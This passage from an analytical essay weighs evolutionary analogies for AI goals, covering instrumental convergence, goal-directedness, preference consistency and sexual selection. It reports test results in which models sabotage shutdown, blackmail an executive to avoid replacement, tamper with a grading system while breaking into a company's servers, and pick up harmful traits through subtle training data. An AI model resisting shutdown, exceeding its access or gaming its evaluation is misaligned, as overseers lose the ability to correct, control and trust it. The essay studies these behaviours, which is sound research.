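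These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real system. The model does make the comparison with dogs more precise by showing that domestication depends on people selecting accurately and on the animals continuing to need them. For now, developers control copying much more than they could with the model's autonomous lineages, so there is little reason to think that selection among AI systems has already produced a survival drive.

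### What AI systems have done in tests

Self-preserving behaviour in tests of AI systems has two further possible explanations. Language models learn from text by people who fear death and from fiction about machines that resist shutdown, so they may copy the behaviour. Reinforcement learning may also give them a habit of getting past obstacles, if it rewards finishing the task.

In an experiment reported in 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind put simple agents in a small grid where an interruption stopped them half the time on the way to a goal. A button elsewhere in the grid disabled the interruption, and at least one standard learning algorithm learned to press it. The agents had never learned from human text, so they couldn't have copied this behaviour from people. They also had no ancestors that competed to survive, which favours the view that the drive comes from the task, although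 the algorithm found the behaviour by trial and error and not by reasoning about death. The researchers had supplied the button, so the result shows that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. It still interfered in 7 out of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown.

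Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since they also told the model to finish the problems. When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. A strong survival drive should not vanish after one clarifying sentence, so a habit of completing tasks explains their result better. Ambiguity doesn't explain every case, because Palisade later found that some newer models interfered despite explicit instructions not to. The rate of interference also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation, as we would expect if models were partly copying a familiar story.

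In Anthropic's agentic-misalignment tests, also from 2025, 16 models from several companies managed email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. GPT-4.1, a successor to the model that had given Thorstad a reassuring answer, did so in 80 per cent.

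In the most informative version, the models were told that their replacement would have the same goals. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goals would have little reason to resist, but several models still resorted to blackmail. This counts against the view that the drive derives purely from other goals, and favours the explanation that the models copied a fear that natural selection gave to people.

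The scenario was also contrived, with a secret that made blackmail an obvious option. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was a test. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this kind of research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too heavily on anecdotes and generous interpretation. Their criticism applies more to claims about what the models want than to the measured rates.

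A real incident in July 2026 suggests a different motive. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Lo and Zhao note that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

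The agents sought access because it could help their score, whether they reasoned their way to it or training had made it a habit, so a fear of death isn't needed to explain their behavior. This is better evidence for resource-seeking than for self-preservation. It also makes Gallow's milk delivery example less reassuring, because the agents' task was limited too, and that didn't limit the means they used.

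## Whether strong optimization produces goal-directed agents

The argument for instrumental convergence starts from an AI that has goals and chooses actions for their expected effects on those goals. Natural selection and gradient descent both produce things that do something well, but doing something well does not require having goals.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimized from systems that are optimizers. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by a standard it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs and picked one that works. The cap does no searching itself, so it isn't an optimizer, however well it works. Whether a system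 is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings, which its behaviour may not reveal.

A goal-directed agent is a system that selects actions for their expected results and changes them when circumstances change. It may not need to search through many plans, but serving a purpose, as a bottle cap does, is not enough to make something an agent.

### Describing a system as if it had goals

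The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, whatever is happening inside it. Dennett doubted that there was a sharp line between really having goals and behaving as if one had them.

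Biologists take a similar approach when they say that a female rat kills malformed offspring because she doesn't want to waste resources on them. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this agential thinking. The University of Bristol's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* describes it as treating a living thing as a goal-seeker and its traits as strategies for surviving or reproducing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha thinks this works only for things with unity of purpose, meaning that their traits serve a single end. Organisms qualify more readily than genes or groups because an organism's traits generally serve its fitness.

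Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes agential thinking from the claim that an animal acts on a mental representation of its goal. The forecasts about AI depend on something like this claim about representation. Reaching the same end from many starting points isn't enough, because the marble in Beatty's bowl also does that.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for goal-directed action. The first is whether the animal stops acting when it no longer values the result. If a rat presses a lever for food and keeps pressing after experimenters make it dislike that food, it is acting out of habit. The second is whether the animal notices which action causes the result, and changes its behaviour when a different action starts to produce it. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha considers the second too strict, since an animal could act on beliefs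 and desires without being able to learn new causal relations.

### A bacterium, a plant, a wasp and a crow

*E. coli* swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food has been rising over the last few seconds, so on average it moves towards food. We can say that its goal is to find food, but all it needs is a chemical record of whether the concentration is rising. The mechanism doesn't represent a place with more food or compare ways of getting there.

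A plant shoot bends towards light because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there grow longer. Okasha reports that some biologists call plants literally intelligent because plants adjust to their surroundings. By that standard almost all living things have agency, but agency in this sense is too weak to support a forecast about AI that plans.

The digger wasp *Sphex* looks much more like a planner. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and checked the burrow again, and repeated this about 40 times. When Fabre tried another colony, the wasps stopped checking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight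 in. Philosophers have often retold the first result as proof that the wasp follows a fixed routine. The second suggests that her routine is less rigid than that, although it doesn't show that she represents a goal.

The evidence is best for crows. In 2019 Romana Gruber and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a problem that required using one tool to get another, then using the second tool to get food. The crows couldn't see one part of the problem from another, so they had to keep the next step in mind while working on the current one. The scrub jays that stopped looking for worms once the worms would have rotted also come close to passing Dickinson's test of value.

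A detour around an obstacle is weak evidence of planning until someone has changed the scene and seen how the animal responds. *Portia* spiders appear to study the terrain before making long detours to reach prey, and they lose sight of the prey on the way. But Okasha cites experiments in which the spider turned out to be following a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

### Where agency evolved

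Most successful organisms don't plan. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that plants contain about 80 per cent of the carbon in living things, bacteria about 13 per cent, and animals less than half a per cent. Selection has been improving bacteria for billions of years without turning them into planners. So strong selection is not enough to produce agency, and most of life is evidence against any prediction of agency that relies on strength of optimization alone.

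Mobility seems to be one condition for the evolution of goal-directed agents. A sea squirt begins life as a swimming larva with a simple brain. When it settles permanently on a rock, it breaks down its tail and much of its larval nervous system. But many animals move without planning, and jellyfish have done so for more than 500 million years.

Another condition is an environment that varies at the right pace. Animals don't need to learn if it hardly changes, because genes can supply the right response, and if it changes constantly, whatever they learn is soon out of date. In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that fruit flies evolved to learn better when bred in conditions where they had to learn which of two fruit-flavoured foods was bitter, and the bitter one changed between generations. The next year they found that the larvae of these flies competed less well when food was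 short. Selection favours learning only where its benefits outweigh such drawbacks.

The philosopher Michael Trestman has argued that active animals with good senses and bodies capable of varied, controlled movement evolved in only three of the 35 or so major animal groups. These are the vertebrates and their relatives, the arthropods, and the molluscs, specifically octopuses and their relatives. Most of the good candidates for flexible planning are in these groups. Crows and apes probably evolved planning separately, and octopuses are a more distantly related candidate, but the ancestors of all three already had neurons. This is reasonable evidence that agency evolves repeatedly among mobile animals with nervous systems, but there is almost no evidence that it would evolve without nervous systems.

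Three groups are also too few to show which condition matters most, because mobility, good senses and varied surroundings usually occur together. Machine learning researchers can vary these conditions separately.

### When training might produce an inner optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues consider whether training, which is an optimizer, could produce a network that is also an optimizer. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and many people call it an inner optimizer. Their biological example is humans, because evolution selected brains that search for ways to reach their own goals.

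They expect an inner optimizer to be more likely when the tasks are diverse. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network gains nothing by searching. In chess nearly every game reaches a new position, and no list of rules covers them all. Hubinger and colleagues describe the trade-off with a toy model. Suppose that training has a total budget P of optimization to spend, and that there are N kinds of task, each requiring a completely different strategy. Training can spend f(x) of the budget on giving the network an ability x to search for itself, and the rest on tuning it separately for each task. The optimization applied to each task is then

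(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

The tuning has to be divided among N tasks, but the ability to search helps with all of them. For illustration, suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With one kind of task, the best choice is to spend 0.25% of the budget on search. With ten kinds it is 25%, and with 20 or more it is the whole budget.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that tasks have nothing in common. Real tasks overlap, and a large network may learn rules of thumb that work for many of them.

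A bias towards simplicity favours search, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze. A large network and memory for intermediate results also favour search. Learning to predict people might too, since people plan and a network could reuse what it learned about planning. A penalty on computing time discourages search by favouring answers prepared in advance. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the inner optimizer through small improvements, which is difficult if half a search procedure is useless.

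One of their considerations weakens the comparison with evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify every connection in a brain, so it has to encode general procedures for building one and for learning. Gradient descent sets each of a network's parameters directly, so it is under less pressure to find a compact general procedure and might produce many special rules instead.

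Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments, but in 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure. They found that the network represented its future moves, and that they could change its behaviour by changing those representations. The network had a memory and had practised on many different puzzles, as we would expect from the theory. This shows that training can produce internal planning, at least for a puzzle where planning helps a lot.

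### What a general agent has to know

A planner needs to predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each situation, leads to each possible next situation.

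The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a button opens a door with some unknown probability, and a robot must choose between two targets for the next 100 presses: the door opens more than k times, or it opens k times or fewer. A competent robot will choose "more" when k is 0 and "fewer" when k is 100. Somewhere in between it switches, and the k at which it switches shows roughly how often the door opens. Anyone who gives the robot enough choices like this can reconstruct the probabilities from its answers.

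The accuracy depends on how good the agent is. Let n be the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the goals it can handle. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If p is the true probability, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, and about 0.03 for one that can handle 501. In experiments with a simulated environment of 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average.

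Richens and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results is an exception, because it can perform its task perfectly even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The theorem also assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can fully observe and where every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

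The theorem supports the prediction that if an AI is good at a wide range of long tasks, it will have learned how its world works. This doesn't apply to bacteria, because they don't pursue a wide range of goals. But the theorem assumes goal-directed competence, so it can't show that optimization produces agents. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show that the agent uses its model of the world to plan. And whoever questions the agent supplies the goals, so the theorem leaves open whether the agent has any of its own.

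### From consistent choices to utility maximization

An older argument for goal-directed agency is based on the consistency of preferences. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A waiter could charge her a penny to swap her tea for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. After these trades, which economists call a money pump, she would have her tea back and three pence less.

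Two conditions prevent such cycles and allow us to give every outcome a number, called its utility, that is higher for preferred outcomes. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two outcomes, counting indifference as a comparison, and transitive if preferring x to y and y to z always means preferring x to z. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if preferences between gambles meet some further conditions, the agent will choose as if to maximize its average utility, weighted by probability. The argument for AI then runs as follows:

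1. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources.
2. Strong optimization removes tendencies that waste resources.
3. Strongly optimized systems will therefore have consistent preferences.
4. Anything with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes a utility function.

Therefore strongly optimized systems will be goal-directed agents that maximize utility.

The main objection, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah set out in 2018, is that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. We can give a bottle cap a utility of 1 for behaving exactly as bottle caps do and 0 for anything else, and it will maximize this perfectly. Richens and colleagues make a similar observation about a system that acts at random. The customer in the café needn't be inconsistent either, since she may enjoy swapping drinks and think it worth three pence. To rule this out, we have to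 assume that she cares only about which drink she ends up with and how much money she has. The argument has some force if we make an assumption like this, but the assumption already includes much of the agency the argument was supposed to prove.

The second premise is doubtful too, because optimization removes a weakness only if something exploits it. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported that some grey jays made intransitive choices between small numbers of raisins placed at different distances inside a tube. Jays had apparently never faced that combination often enough for natural selection to remove the inconsistency.

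### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for consistent preferences. They repeatedly made each model choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent did. A single utility scale also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

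The bottle-cap objection doesn't apply to these results, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and a system without a stable ranking would have failed the test. But a system can rank outcomes without trying to bring them about, just as a film critic can rank a thousand films consistently without trying to get any of them made. Larger models also ranked outcomes more similarly to one another. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data, so the models' agreement is not independent evidence of where optimization leads.

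The format of the questions may also have created some of the consistency, because the models had to answer "A" or "B" even if they had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the high-level findings did not replicate when the options included indifference.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but rankings of similar outcomes varied a good deal. The rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. If one life in the first region was worth ten in the second when the model wrote an essay, it might be worth four or 25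 in a Reddit post. A model that varies this much is difficult to treat as one agent, because it lacks much of the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an organism.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran something close to Dickinson's test of value. After confirming that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, they gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which could be one the model ranked high or low. Judges that couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

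The models could do better work. When the prompt urged them to try hard, judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. They also wrote worse entries when what the sponsor would fund was plainly harmful. The lack of an effect therefore seems to come from the rankings, which apparently don't motivate the models' work as a wage might motivate a person. The rankings may still influence other decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do. Watching a model act is a better way to find out what it pursues than asking it to rank outcomes.

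### Systematic and random errors

An agent with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems fail like this or fail unpredictably. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

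The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family the same tasks many times, including science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions need more thought.

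Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimization procedure step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

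Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that only a vanishingly small share of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed goal. Training can still produce behavior that rare, as it does when a model learns to write grammatical English. Like the theorem about shutdown, their argument counts possible systems without showing which ones training selects.

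Their measurements are better evidence, but they have limits. A model can become more incoherent by this measure while making fewer errors of both kinds. The tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, training objectives that matched them reasonably well. The researchers warn that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The models they tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face was hardly random. The same system can make incoherent errors on hard questions and persistently pursue a badly chosen reward.

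### Agents made on purpose

According to Hägele and colleagues, language models are not optimizers until someone trains them to act as optimizers. Developers now do this deliberately, using reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing long tasks, and they supply the tools and memory those tasks require. The agency of deployed systems is therefore weak evidence that optimization tends to produce agency by itself. Similarly, citrate-eating bacteria appeared quickly under direct selection, but this didn't show that the trait would soon appear in Lenski's flasks.

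Language models are a poor test even before this training, because they learn from text written by people who plan. A network that predicts such text may learn to imitate planning, as Hubinger and colleagues suspected. Systems that learned from data without any agents in it and weren't rewarded for reaching goals, such as a network trained only to forecast the weather, would be a better test. If such a network turned out to choose its forecasts for their effects on the world, the claim that strong optimization leads to agency would have much better support than it has now.

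We can predict with some confidence that many AI systems will be agents, because customers want work done and developers train systems to do it. That prediction depends on what developers choose to build, so it doesn't extend to every powerful system. Neither plants nor the theorems give us much reason to expect a highly optimized weather-forecasting model to start planning.

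## Runaway sexual selection and the values that optimization fixes

Even if we knew that a trained system would pursue goals, we would still want to know which ones. Biologists have modelled one kind of evolved preference in detail, the preference of females for certain features in their mates. A peacock's tail probably makes him easier to catch, yet peahens prefer males with impressive tails. The British geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher explained in 1915, and more fully in 1930, how such a preference could spread without helping anyone survive.

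### Fisher's process

Suppose some females of a bird species prefer long-tailed males, perhaps because long tails once went with good health. The rest follows in four steps:

1. These females mate with long-tailed males. Their offspring tend to inherit genes for long tails and genes for the preference, although only sons grow the tails and only daughters do the choosing.
2. Long-tailed sons attract more mates, so genes for long tails become more common. Genes for the preference spread with them, because many of the same birds carry both.
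3. With more choosy females around, a long tail brings even more matings. Tails get longer and the preference gets stronger.
4. Tails stop growing when the extra matings no longer make up for the males that die young.

In runaway selection, females' preference for a male trait and the trait itself are inherited together and drive each other to extremes. The only benefit females get from their choice is attractive sons.

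### A line of possible outcomes

Fisher gave this argument in words. In 1981 Russell Lande turned it into equations for traits that many genes affect. *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) reviews about 20 later models that use his framework.

Let z be the average male's tail length, in centimetres above the length that is best for survival, and let y be the length that the average female prefers. Natural selection pulls z towards 0, and female choice pulls it towards y. In the version of the model in Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, the two forces balance when

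y = (1 + α)z

where α is the strength of natural selection relative to female choice. If α is 0.5, tails of 2 cm are in balance with a preference for 3 cm, tails of 4 cm with a preference for 6 cm, and so on. The possible outcomes form a line, and selection doesn't favour any point on it over the others. Lande and Arnold (1985) describe evolution along the line as indeterminate, because in this model a female's preference doesn't affect how many offspring she has.

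Away from the line, the averages change in each generation by

change in z = ½Gβ

change in y = ½Bβ

β is the strength of selection on tails, and G is the genetic variance in tail length. B is the genetic covariance, which measures how strongly genes for long tails and genes for preferring them occur together. The preference changes only through B, as a side effect of selection on tails.

For a numerical example, let G be 0.4 and β be (y − 1.5z) ÷ 10. Tails start at the best length for survival, but females prefer them 3 cm longer. What happens next depends on B:

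| | B = 0.2 | B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tail length, first generation | +0.06 cm | +0.06 cm |
| Change in preferred length, first generation | +0.03 cm | +0.12 cm |
| Distance from balance (y − 1.5z), initially 3 | 2.94 | 3.03 |
| Outcome | Tails settle at 3 cm, with a preference for 4.5 cm | Runaway |

With the smaller covariance, the distance from balance shrinks by 2 per cent in each generation. With the larger one it grows by 1 per cent, so it doubles about every 70 generations and evolution keeps accelerating. The general condition for runaway is

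B ÷ G > 1 + α

This condition is demanding because a covariance can't exceed √(GH), where H is the genetic variance in preference, so in this example H would have to be more than 2.25 times G. Mead and Arnold suspect that stable outcomes are the most common in nature. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* checked Lande's condition in simulations, and no run met it for one model of mate choice. A stable outcome can still include a greatly exaggerated tail.

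Mark Kirkpatrick found a similar line in 1982 in a simpler model, with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. Over some range, each proportion of choosy females has a matching proportion of ornamented males at which the ornament's harm to survival balances its mating advantage. His model can't produce a true runaway, because a single gene can't keep making a tail longer. The line may be fragile. Heisler and Curtsinger reported in 1990 that it disappeared in nearly every case they simulated when each animal carried two copies of each gene, as most animals do.

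### How history chooses the preference

In the stable case, the outcome depends on where the population started, which is contingency in Beatty's causal-dependence sense. If females had first preferred tails 4 cm longer rather than 3 cm longer, tails would have settled at 4 cm and the preference at 6 cm.

Populations that start out identical can diverge too, because genetic drift moves them along the line and selection doesn't bring them back. After t generations, the variance in average tail length among populations of size N is roughly

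H(1 − r²)t ÷ (N(1 + α − B/G)²)

where r is the genetic correlation between tail and preference. With B = 0.2, H = 0.4 and populations of 1,000, the standard deviation after 10,000 generations is about 1.7 cm. The spread is much faster when B/G is close to the threshold for runaway, because the denominator is then close to zero. Uyeda and colleagues simulated thousands of pairs of populations that began at the same point. They found that even in populations of 1,000 or more, drift could quickly make females of one population unlikely to accept males of the other.

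The direction of the preference is more predictable than Lande's model implies. His equations don't favour long tails over short ones, so preferences for reduced ornaments should be just as common. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, found 40 species in which mates choose by a feature of body shape or size, and in 34 of them the preference was unambiguously for a larger one. They think this is because large ornaments are easier to see and compare, although they admit that biologists may have overlooked some small ones. Someone who knew how eyes work could therefore predict the direction of the preference, but not how far it would go.

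### When choosing has a cost

Lande's line exists only if being choosy doesn't reduce a female's survival or reproduction. But a choosy female may spend time searching for a mate, or meet a predator on the way. In 1991, Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed how much difference even a small reduction makes.

At first, selection on tails is much stronger than the cost of choosing, so the population moves to the line as before. On the line, selection on tails is zero, so the preference no longer gains anything through the covariance, and the cost slowly weakens it. In the numerical example, a cost that would by itself reduce the preferred length by 0.1 per cent per generation halves both the preference and the tail in about 460 generations. The decline is faster than 0.1 per cent because the shortening of tails also reduces the preference. The population ends with no preference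 and no ornament, wherever on the line it started.

Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee also found that a costly preference could last if mutations shorten tails more often than they lengthen them. Mutation then keeps tails slightly shorter than the length at which selection on them would balance, so selection keeps favouring longer tails, and the preference keeps gaining through its covariance with tail length. At one tail length, this gain equals the preference's cost. The line of equilibria is therefore reduced to a single point, and the starting preference no longer determines the outcome.

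Costly preferences don't always make evolution this predictable. According to *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, runaway still occurs in a wide range of models with such preferences. In other models, ornaments and preferences grow and shrink in an endless cycle. Pomiankowski and Iwasa (1998) suggest in *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection* that this process may be an important reason why closely related populations look different. Biologists would have to measure how strongly selection acts on the preference itself to know which model applies to a species, but Mead and Arnold found no such measurements in 2004.

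### Honest signals and sensory biases

A preference might instead exist because it is useful. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments are honest signals of quality because they are a burden that only a healthy male can bear. A female who chooses such a male gets good genes for all her offspring, not only attractive sons. The disagreement predates Zahavi. *Darwin Versus Wallace* traces the idea that ornaments and preferences can evolve together for no practical reason to Darwin's *Descent of Man*, while Alfred Russel Wallace thought ornaments reflected vigour.

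Stalk-eyed flies have provided evidence for both explanations. Their eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, and females normally prefer males with a wide eye-span. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred from males with unusually short stalks for 13 generations, and reported in 1994 that females in that line had come to prefer short stalks, although nobody had selected females for their preferences. Fisher's theory predicts this covariance between trait and preference, and Troy Day reports evidence of similar correlations in many species. But in 2000 Patrice David and colleagues raised stalk-eyed flies on foods of different quality and found that some genetic lines kept wide eye-spans on poor food while others didn't. So eye-span also carries information about a male's genes.

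These results are compatible, because a preference for healthy males also creates a covariance. Mead and Arnold criticize textbooks for presenting Fisher's process and good genes as alternatives, when the question is how much good genes add to Fisher's process. They report a plausible argument that the answer is "not much". If a female's preference correlates at 0.3 with her mate's ornament, and the ornament correlates at 0.2 with his genetic quality, her preference correlates at only about 0.06 with his quality.

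A third possibility is that the preference came first, as a by-product of senses that evolved for other purposes. Male túngara frogs make a whining call, and females prefer calls with short "chucks" added. In the early 1990s Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand added recorded chucks to the calls of a related species whose males never make them, and its females preferred the altered calls. The preference therefore seems older than the chuck, unless the related species once had chucks and lost them. If such sensory biases are common, the starting point on Lande's line isn't arbitrary, because it depends on what the animal's senses already respond to.

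The Yale ornithologist Richard Prum argued in 2010 that biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as their null hypothesis. It requires only that the trait and the preference vary and that offspring inherit them, so anyone who claims that an ornament also signals quality should have to show it. This is a reasonable correction to the habit of assuming that every ornament carries information. But failing to find a benefit doesn't show that the preference is arbitrary, especially when the benefit might be small. The model also assumes that being choosy doesn't reduce the chooser's fitness, which is a strong assumption for a null hypothesis, since even a slight reduction can remove the line of equilibria.

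### Human values and reproductive fitness

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers won't get the goals they train for. Part of their case is a comparison with human evolution, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, because wanting them used to lead to reproduction.
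3. When circumstances changed, people satisfied these desires without reproducing. They invented contraception and the sweetener sucralose.
4. Training rewards an AI's behaviour, and many different sets of desires could produce the same behaviour during training.
5. A powerful AI will therefore probably want things that nobody intended.

Sucralose shows that people can satisfy an evolved desire without getting the benefit that caused it to evolve. It is weaker evidence that such desires are unpredictable, because anyone who knew that our ancestors ate fruit and often went hungry could have predicted a taste for sugar.

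Runaway selection has the opposite strengths as an example. A preference on Lande's line is hard to predict because the environment doesn't determine it, but it still serves reproductive success. When other females prefer long tails, a peahen who shares that preference has sons who will give her more grandchildren. Her preference is therefore a good example of a value that the objective left open, but a poor example of one that diverges from the objective. Step 4 of the argument needs a value that the objective left open, and step 5 needs both kinds.

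### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope criticized earlier versions of this comparison in two 2023 essays. He pointed out that evolution shaped minds only indirectly, by selecting genomes, which specify how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person's experience then shapes their values. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a network's learned connections directly. In his view, training an AI most resembles a child's learning, while evolution most resembles a developer choosing a network's architecture and settings.

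Pope also thinks that step 3 misdescribes what happened. People today who love ice cream have eaten it, found it rewarding and learned to want more. They didn't learn their values on the ancestral savannah and then carry them into a supermarket. Similarly, it isn't surprising if an AI learns to do something after a developer rewards it for doing it.

He is right about the mechanism, and his objection makes sucralose much weaker evidence about AI. Evolution had no way to reward a person for caring about reproductive success, while developers can reward a model directly for honest answers. Jacob Cannell added in 2023 that humans are a success even when judged by reproduction, since there are 8 billion of us. His point counts against calling human evolution a failure so far, though birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries.

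However, comparing training with a child's learning is only partly reassuring. The brain rewards sugar and approval, yet many adults diet, or keep promises that nobody will check. Their values grew out of those rewards but are not desires for the rewards themselves. Most children end up with recognizably human values, but unlike an AI, they all inherit much the same reward system.

Adjusting every parameter directly doesn't specify every value either. The training score depends only on what the network does with the training examples. Gradient descent directly shaped each of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, yet they handled unusual sentences very differently. Defenders of the evolutionary comparison can fairly say that it was only meant to show that optimization can produce a system whose goals differ from what it was optimized for. But a single example can't support the "probably"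 in step 5, which needs evidence from trained models.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls, then had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The training increased how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12 per cent of the time to more than 60 per cent. A copy trained on lists from a model with harmful tendencies also became more harmful, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

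A toy model with two parameters, p and q, shows how this can happen. Both parameters start at 0. The numbers the model generates depend on p + q, and its preference for owls depends on q alone. Someone raises q to 1 in one copy of the model, so its p + q is also 1. A second copy learns to match the first copy's numbers, so its p + q must also rise to 1. Gradient descent changes p and q equally, because they affect the sum equally, so both end at 0.5. The second copy has acquired half of the first copy's preference for owls by learning from numbers unrelated to owls.

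Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose two networks start with the same parameters and one changes slightly. If the other takes a small training step to imitate the changed network's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't move its parameters away from those of the changed network. The proof doesn't cover networks with different starting parameters, and in the experiments the trait generally didn't pass between models of different origin. Shared origin matters here, as it does in homology. If a company trains each model on the previous one's output, an accidental preference could persist for several generations, and finding it in all of them would not be evidence of convergence.

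### Broad changes after narrow training

Also in 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to eight unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model's change in behaviour must have depended on what the request implied about the motive for writing it. *Nature* published an extended version of the study in January 2026.

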